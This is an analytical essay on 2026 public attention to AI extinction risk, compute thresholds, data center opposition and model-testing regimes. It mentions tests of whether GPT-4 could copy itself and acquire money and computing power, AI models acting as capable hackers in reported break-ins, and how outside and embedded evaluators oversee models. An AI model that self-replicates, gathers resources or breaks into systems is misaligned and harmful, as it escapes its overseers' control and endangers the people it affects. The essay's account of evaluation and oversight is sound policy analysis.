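| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90 million in 24 hours; 171 million about a week later |

The lower figure for Sharma comes from Lichtenberg and the higher one from UnHerd. Even by the higher figure, Coxon's post had about 13 times as many views.

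New views of Coxon's post also fell quickly, from about 75 million a day to roughly 4 million a day within the week. This estimate is based on Forlini (2026), which reports that the post passed 150 million views in about two days, and on the first-day and first-week figures in Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. It only measures interest in one post on one platform, where a "view" means the post appeared on someone's screen.

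Wikipedia page views allow a better comparison with earlier peaks. Views of the article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record, according to *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. That means the article was getting more views than at any time in 2023. The record may understate the difference in interest, since more than two-thirds of Google searches now end without a click on a link, according to Zuckerman (2026) in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*.

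Google searches for "will AI kill us all" rose by over 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. That could mean a rise from 100 searches to 5,100 or from 100,000 to 5.1 million. Searches for water purification tablets and how to make stone tools also grew by more than 500%.

Politicians and executives responded within days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". On September 12 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside them. Altman, Musk and the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump said the country's only guardrail should be a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the executives' concerns as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit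 Anthropic*.

### October and November 2026

The subject stayed in the news that autumn. According to Newsroom America, an essay in *Time* in early October reported that Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone at 50%. On November 5 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the report came out while the midterm elections dominated the news. Hilgartner and Bosk describe this kind of competition for space.

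Later in November, Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of superintelligent systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Coverage therefore continued, but a list of stories can't show whether there was half as much as in September or a tenth as much. Search data are also hard to interpret. American searches for "super intelligence" tripled in October, but Trump had just begun using the phrase to mean AI in general (Cawley, 2026, *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*). From then on, data for that term combine searches driven by fear of a future system with searches driven by curiosity about Trump's use of the phrase.

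When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, only slightly more than 100 people rallied in San Francisco to demand a ban on self-improving AI, according to Gazetteer SF. Investors pushed the shares 17% above the offer price, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports. Concern about humanity's future barely changed between the Reuters/Ipsos polls of August 2025 and October 2026.

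### What explains the peaks

People can state the threat in one sentence, which helps explain why the issue can return to the news overnight. Simplicity isn't a full explanation, because the threat was just as simple in 2024, when few people were listening. Also, only the outcome is simple. Zuckerman describes an interview in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Coxon how AI could kill everyone. Coxon said a concrete scenario was "actually a tough question", then suggested that a future AI might hack a military drone. Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public with no idea of what to do. By Carmines and Stimson's standard, extinction is an easy issue when people discuss the outcome to avoid, but a hard one when they discuss how to avoid it.

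The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) names the films *The Matrix*, *Terminator* and *War Games* as reasons people already know the story. All three came out before 2000, so they also can't explain changes in attention since 2014. They may make a warning easier to follow, but they give critics an easy way to dismiss it as science fiction.

The messengers' fame could explain the first two peaks in attention, since Hawking and Musk were celebrities and Hinton was one of the field's most respected scientists. But it doesn't explain why the October 2025 statement faded even though its signatories included Hinton and Prince Harry, or why a man almost nobody had heard of drew the most attention.

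Coxon's position as an insider may have mattered more, especially once colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Other experts disagreed, as they had in 2023, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng titled his reply to the extinction statement *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Hugging Face's chief executive said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The Journal's reporters called the belief that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts.

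The issue survived years of little public attention because organisations were paid to work on it. Much of their money comes from people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through giving and careers. Techdirt puts the movement's funding for this work at $1.6 billion and the number of organisations in the hundreds. UnHerd's figures imply about $1 billion. Both estimates come from critics, and neither separates out spending on publicity.

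This network was already in place when Coxon posted. He had asked only about ten people to share his message, but Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, passed it on to 50,000 followers within ten minutes. The attention also helped the organisations. Palisade Research, a nonprofit funded mostly by grants, received several individual donations that week, including one of $40,000. But money can't explain the timing of the attention, because the critics themselves say the network was growing in 2024, when coverage was weak.

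Advances in AI explain more of the timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out just before the 2023 peak, and by 2026 AI models had surpassed people at mathematics and become very capable hackers. But AI also kept improving in between, and progress seems to raise fears of catastrophe mainly when the public can see something new, such as the first widely used chatbot or the first well-documented break-ins. The 2014 warnings are an exception, since most people then had no comparable product to try.

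Lichtenberg adds two explanations for 2026. One is that the public had already turned against the industry. Polls showed opposition to data centers becoming a majority view in February and March, around the time of Sharma's resignation, so Coxon had a more receptive audience. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people encounter it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post first.

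The data center explanation and the break-ins are hard to separate because both came between the height of Sharma's warning and Coxon's. The break-ins didn't cause a surge of this size alone, but they gave people who saw Coxon's post a recent example to connect it with. I think they made the September peak possible and the cascade made it so large, though nobody can test that properly with only one case.

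### Who benefits from the attention

Many critics think the alarm serves the companies that raise it. AlgorithmWatch calls the alarm a strategy for shifting attention. It draws a comparison with Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a proposed transport system that it says he used to undermine plans for high-speed rail in California. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the industry of convincing reporters to spread "doomsday gibberish", although he thinks careless use of AI could kill large numbers of people. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the threat of extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Some of Trump's allies think instead that safety nonprofits worked with Coxon to win regulations they wanted.

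Coxon replied that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, he has since pledged to donate his equity. The companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives as a reason to take their warnings seriously. The article also says that people doubt the warnings because a company can sound hypocritical, or as if it is marketing its product, when it warns of catastrophe while spending enormous sums to speed up development.

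The pauses count somewhat against the theory that the warnings are marketing, since delaying training is expensive. But they did not stop the race, and by mid-November OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models. A company can also both believe its warning and profit from it, so evidence about motives doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

Some critics object less to the companies' motives than to how the warnings draw attention away from other harms. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) points to data centers and AI in warfare. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants people to think less about "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity, and more about "P(dystopia)". He is concerned about governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power. Zuckerman finds this danger much easier to describe than extinction.

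People's worries don't seem to compete in this way. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about present harms in their experiments, and opposition to data centers and interest in extinction both grew in 2026. The evidence on officials' time is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. The international summit in Britain days later focused mainly on extreme risks. Displacement is more likely at a two-day summit because it has much less room for different topics than a long executive order.

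### A plateau or another spike

The result of the durability test depends on the starting date. If the test starts in May 2023, and assuming that coverage fell below a quarter of its peak by early 2025, the issue had faded when the three-year period ended in May 2026. Extending the period to the end of 2026 adds only one clear recovery, and the test requires two. The issue counts as durable by return if the test starts in 2014, because it recovered in both 2023 and 2026 after separate events. Monthly views of the Wikipedia article would make the comparison between 2023 and 2026 more reliable, but most of the evidence for 2014 is people's memories.

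September 2026 was a higher peak, so coverage has to stay at a higher level to count as a new plateau. If coverage that month is set to 100, it would have to stay above 25 until September 2029. Less than three months of evidence can't show whether it will, just as early coverage of AIDS couldn't show whether attention to AIDS would last.

The amount of attention AI risk gets in the next quiet period will be more informative than the next headline. Downs expected problems to attract more attention after their cycle than before it, so the useful comparison is with early 2026, when the podcast discussed why people had stopped talking about the subject. Proposals in Congress and new state laws on auditing could give reporters regular reasons to return to it, as could disputes about the evidence. Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's report, and OpenAI's own study found only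 a small increase in how fast its models were improving, according to Mother Jones.

Many of the new warnings also include dates. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-founded the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that he feared people might lose control of their future within three to 12 months. A date makes a warning more urgent and easier to check. If 2027 ends without a disaster or an obvious leap in AI, editors may give the next resignation about as much space as they gave Leike's. Another break-in that did more damage, to a victim people depend on, could keep the issue in the news even if no one resigns.

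## Compute, from training thresholds to data centers

Polls showed that most Americans opposed data centers months before Coxon resigned. Data centers house the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Since 2023, governments have also regulated AI based on how many calculations those chips perform during training. These rules have mostly occupied regulators and researchers, while data centers were on the ballot in ten states in November 2026.

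### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform each second. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. To reach 10^25 in a week, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips at top speed, and more in practice because chips run slower in real training.

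For many language models, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

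One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

That is less than a hundredth of 10^25. With the same data, a model would need about 500 billion parameters to reach that threshold. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

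Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It leaves out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of any larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learned from. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that later adjustments usually add about 1% and that many companies make them repeatedly.

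### Where the thresholds came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model that large. Heim and Koessler say the drafters wanted to catch future models. The EU chose 10^25, which probably covered several existing models, including GPT-4. The European Commission says in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that its threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that a training run that size costs tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimate only about $7 million, because they count only chip rental for the final run and assume a low price. Neither threshold marks a point at which researchers know that models become dangerous.

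| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August |
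| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Starts in January 2027 |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Because it was an executive order, he didn't need Congress. The EU's threshold is in a law, which is harder to cancel, but the threshold alone doesn't settle which models face the duties tied to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the line.

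The American compute threshold returned in state law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). This pattern fits Kingdon's account. Specialists had already argued over the number and drafted rules around it, so state lawmakers had a proposal ready when the federal one disappeared.

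### Why specialists kept returning to compute

Regulators would ideally find dangerous models by testing what each one can do, but testing takes a lot of work and requires a finished model. Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter to decide which models to test. Developers can estimate it before training starts, since they need the figure for their budgets. A cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The EU already does something similar with online platforms, which take on extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users.

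Compute also depends on a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a handful of cloud companies run many of the largest clusters. A government could check a developer's claims against these companies' records. So far, governments have mostly had to trust developers, because existing thresholds rely on self-reported figures (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

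Even an accurate count of training compute is only a rough guide to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect, so they oppose using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### What weakened the measure

As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses models that it would once have caught. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over it. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81 models, respectively.

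*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. A higher threshold would reduce the number of models to assess, but it would do nothing about efficient models that stay below it.

GPT-5 made the efficiency problem harder to ignore. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes earlier GPT models as roughly 100 times larger than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks.

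OpenAI got more out of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data. In Epoch AI's illustration, a level of performance that once took $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training could be reached with $20 million and $2 million, using new methods for teaching models to reason. These figures are estimates, because OpenAI had not published its own. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. GPT-5 may well have crossed the EU's compute threshold anyway. But using a threshold to find the most advanced models assumes that the model with the most training compute is the most capable, and GPT-5's release showed that this isn't always true.

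Erben and colleagues add that some models now improve their answers by doing more computation while they respond to a user. A training threshold doesn't count this computation. The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train a parent model, so a small model that learned from a very large one could stay under the threshold.

### A debate with a small audience

Indirect evidence suggests that few members of the public followed any of this. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that even research on compute thresholds was scarce. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders helped draft the code of practice that spells out the duties under the EU law, which is a lot for a technical document but very few compared with an electorate. Biden's order and the EU law also both appeared before August 2025, when "AI regulation" first rose in the relative search index that Trippenbach and colleagues used.

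Familiarity with data centers was also low. In a June 2026 survey of 2,023 adults, only 16% felt they knew a lot about them, according to CBS News' *More favor than oppose data centers in their area* (2026). People still took sides, and contrary to that headline, more than twice as many opposed a new data center in their area as favored one.

### How data centers became a mass issue

A large data center uses electricity day and night, and if a utility has to build power lines or plants to supply it, other customers may pay part of the cost. Many data centers also use water for cooling, their fans and generators can be loud, and the largest occupy former farmland. People can object to any of these without knowing what the computers inside are doing.

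Organisers had been working on the issue before most national politicians took it up. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers on their doorsteps. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Democrats rallied around the issue about a year before the midterms.

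By autumn, every major poll found more opposition than support, although the questions varied. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes its authors' survey of 1,000 adults. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) covers a *New York Times*/Siena poll, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) covers one by Quinnipiac. The table also includes a Heatmap survey reported in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) and an Ohio Northern University poll reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

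| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Where the data centers would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conversation, August | Adults | Their community | 65% |
| Heatmap, August | The public | Their community | 75% |
| Times/Siena, September | Likely voters | Anywhere in the US | 61% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Voters | Their community | Nearly 75% |
| Ohio Northern, October | Ohio adults | Their community | 55% |
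| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | Adults | Anywhere in the US | About 67% |
| National exit poll, November | People who voted | Their community | 76% |

Each pollster asked a different question, so the figures don't form a trend. Majorities opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, which shows that people weren't only objecting to having them nearby. The Pulse of NH reports that opposition to local ones was even higher.

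Republicans were more divided than Democrats. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Republicans opposed a local AI data center, compared with 85% of Democrats. Trump voters in the Times/Siena poll supported building AI data centers in the US by 49% to 47%.

### Bans, caps and pauses

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals differ because trackers use different definitions and dates. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry.

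Some headlines described all of these votes as bans, but the measures varied widely:

- Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centers outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).
- Several places, particularly in the Midwest, capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts.
- A Kansas measure banned facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years.
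- A measure in Maine imposed a 180-day pause.
- Some measures required voters to approve large projects.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. The measure was not about a particular data center. About half of the measures that passed were in Ohio, so the results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the number of states suggests. The polls are better evidence.

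Texas tried to slow construction through state permits. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

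These decisions had delayed little construction by early November. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had held up only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, so the November votes will mostly affect later ones.

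### The case for building them

Data centers pay local taxes, create construction work and run ordinary services such as video streaming as well as AI. In the June survey, slightly more people thought data centers were good for tax revenue and the local economy than thought they were bad. Half expected more jobs in the short term, but far fewer expected them to last. This distinction is reasonable, since building a large data center takes many more workers than running it.

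The national argument for data centers is about competition, especially with China. Trump says that guardrails on AI would hold America back, and his supporters can make the same case against limits on data centers. Americans were divided in June on whether the country needs more of them to remain competitive. Even people who accept the argument have a reason to want the next data center built in another town, because they would share in any national advantage without living beside it.

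The Cato Institute (2026) defends data centers as important infrastructure but thinks local communities should be free to reject them. It opposes a national ban and warns that American towns could lose investment to places such as Malaysia, where Google has announced a $15 billion expansion. Local limits may also help companies that have already built data centers, since they could charge higher rents if new sites become harder to approve, according to National Law Review.

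### Simplicity, experience and the power to refuse

As predicted earlier, data centers have attracted far more public attention than compute thresholds. They are easier to picture, closer to people's lives and easier for voters to block, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Details of the opposition help somewhat in telling these explanations apart.

Simplicity explains why people could form a view quickly, but not why they did so in 2025 and 2026, since server buildings were just as easy to picture ten years earlier. Voters also passed some quite technical rules. A 25-megawatt cap is a numerical threshold, like 10^25 operations, and critics say it is hard to measure and has no clear technical basis. Voters seem to accept technical remedies when the harm is familiar, which fits Cizmar's observation that people judge results more easily than policies.

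Evidence that personal experience drives opposition to data centers is mixed. Ohio has more than 250 data centers, yet opposition there was lower than in the national polls and differed little between cities, suburbs and farming areas. If living near a data center were the main cause, we would expect higher opposition in Ohio and larger differences between those areas. However, everyone gets electricity bills, which could make the issue obtrusive even for people who have never seen a data center. Energy prices also rose in 2026 because of the conflict with Iran, so some people may have blamed data centers for increases that had other causes. Researchers could test whether bills drive opposition by comparing customers whose bills rose because of data centers with customers of other utilities.

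Data centers probably stay in the news mainly because communities can refuse them. A town can deny a building permit, and citizens in some places can put the question on the ballot themselves, as they did for more than half of the November measures. Each application, hearing and vote gives local reporters a story. Training thresholds don't come up for a vote at town meetings. Without the local votes on data centers, polls would still have shown opposition, but that opposition would have had fewer ways to become news or law.

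Most voters also lose little by refusing a local data center. They may give up some tax revenue, but their chatbots will still work. Downs expected people to lose interest once they realised what they would have to sacrifice for a remedy, and here developers and landowners bear most of the loss. A national ban that made AI services slower or more expensive would test the opposition more severely.

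### Does the opposition carry over to AI safety?

When people explain their opposition to data centers, most talk about local effects. In The Conversation's survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. In the Times/Siena poll, 18% gave dislike or distrust of AI as their main concern, and another 10% gave its regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns on AI risk as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centers represent voters' fear that AI will replace them. This interpretation suits his cause, but people may also find it easier to tell a pollster about water than about a general unease.

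CBS News found that voters who saw AI as harmful were more likely to oppose a local data center. In the Quinnipiac poll, about seven in ten voters preferred a candidate who supports AI guardrails, and a similar share opposed a local data center. These could be largely the same people, but if 70% of voters hold each view, the share holding both could be as low as 40%. It would be 49% if the views were unrelated. A share well above 49% would suggest that the views are connected, although party loyalty could explain that without either concern causing the other.

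Support for one cause could still fail to help the other because the remedies differ. Suppose a town caps a data center at 25 megawatts, and each Nvidia H100 chip uses 1,400 watts, including cooling and other equipment. The building could run about 17,900 chips. The Commission's guidelines list an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second and assume training uses half of it. At that rate, the building could reach 10^25 operations in about 13 days and 10^26 in just over four months. A data center that satisfies the cap could therefore train a model large enough to trigger the EU's safety duties.

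Companies could also settle the local complaints without making AI any safer. They could pay for their own power lines, use less water and build away from homes. Trump has already persuaded technology companies to promise to pay their own way, under what he calls the "ratepayer protection pledge". If such measures ended the opposition, that would show the concern was mainly about the data centers themselves. If opponents went on to demand safety tests for the AI models inside them, that would be good evidence that concern about data centers had led to concern about AI safety.

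Nobody has yet followed the same voters for long enough to find out. We also don't know how much data centers affected the midterms. In a survey described in The Conversation, opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after adjusting for party and ideology, but the survey measured intentions at one moment. In the September Times/Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on data centers (42% to 40%). In an October poll by the same pollsters, less than 1% considered AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote, according to the Cato Institute. Arkansas and North Dakota have more local votes scheduled for December, and a statewide proposal that failed to qualify in Ohio may return.

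## Testing and evaluation of AI models

Towns can refuse data centers, but voters have no comparable say over how developers test their models. Officials have still worked on model testing every year since 2023, mostly while the public was paying attention to other issues.

To test a model for a dangerous ability, evaluators pick something harmful that the model might do or help with, such as breaking into a computer network, and write tasks that are steps towards it. They let the model try each task several times, usually with tools such as a web browser, and compare its success rate with a level they chose beforehand. A high score is a reason to add safeguards or hold back the model's release, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have done better with other tools or instructions.

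At first, testing was up to the developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to check whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power on its own. The testers found it ineffective at these tasks. No law required OpenAI to invite them or act on their findings.

### Bletchley and the first institutes

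Governments took up the subject that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged that the risks of new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release.

The summit's official documents differ on how much the governments agreed to. In its summary as chair, the UK government (2023) wrote that the governments had "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. In the statement on testing, the governments only recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside tests took place, in line with their own laws. No company became legally required to hand over a model.

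Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and told it to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The United States announced a similar institute that week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable.

### New names in 2025

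France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone writes that the change since Bletchley is perhaps the best illustration of how much policymakers' interest has varied. She suggests several causes, including changes of government and a growing sense of competition over AI.

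Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new brief covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, but not bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group, saw the British institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign of a turn towards defence.

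The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also be industry's main contact in government and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

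MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described this as the same core mission under a new name, with support from industry and both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a deeper shift, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. Each is partly right, because both institutes were still meant to test for the abilities that worry security officials, but ministers now gave different reasons for the tests. The British brief also did not cover algorithmic bias.

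In November 2026 the British institute passed the simpler test of whether a policy lasts, having operated for three years under governments of both main parties.

### The commitments of 2026

Officials and companies adopted several measures on outside testing in 2026, most of them voluntary.

| Measure | Date | What it provides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order | Signed June 2 | Developers can give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days | No |
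| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6 | Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 | Yes, with fines |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 9 | AI auditors must register and meet independence rules from 2029 | Yes, but only auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged in September | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 29 | Six companies use outside auditors and board committees to check their safeguards | No |
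| California SB 813 | In effect from January 2027 | The state recognises independent bodies that assess AI models | No |

Fortune (2026) reported that Trump signed the federal order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. PPC Land (2026) likens the order to the Biden order that Trump revoked, but Biden's was compulsory, while Trump's only invites developers to submit their models.

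The details of the federal process are confidential. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release them. Until he does, outsiders can't tell which models officials have reviewed or what they looked for.

Illinois went furthest. Its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the compute threshold in California's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and recommend improvements where it hasn't. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each.

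In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own published framework require, rather than testing the model itself. The company chooses the level at which an ability counts as dangerous, so it could choose a lax level, follow it and pass.

California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it, judging by the bill summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version starts in 2029 and bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, though it also forbids audits by anyone whose interests would impair their independence. Changes like these rarely make the news, and we would expect quiet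 politics to favour business in such cases.

SB 813 is also voluntary. The state will set standards of expertise and independence for "independent verification organizations", according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Before the bill passed, California State Assembly staff explained that a covered audit could check a model against state law or an advanced safety standard.

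The White House accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies will work out standards among themselves, and the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

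Testing shortly before release can miss incidents that happen earlier, a weakness that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, address. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a government review in the last 30 days before release could have come too late. Embedded evaluators could at least watch such tests as they happen.

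### Why testing keeps coming back

Evaluators have more work to do with every important new model, because results for the previous one may no longer apply. Tests also stop being useful as models improve, as happened in 2026 to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often on long tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written like this:

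p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
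|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

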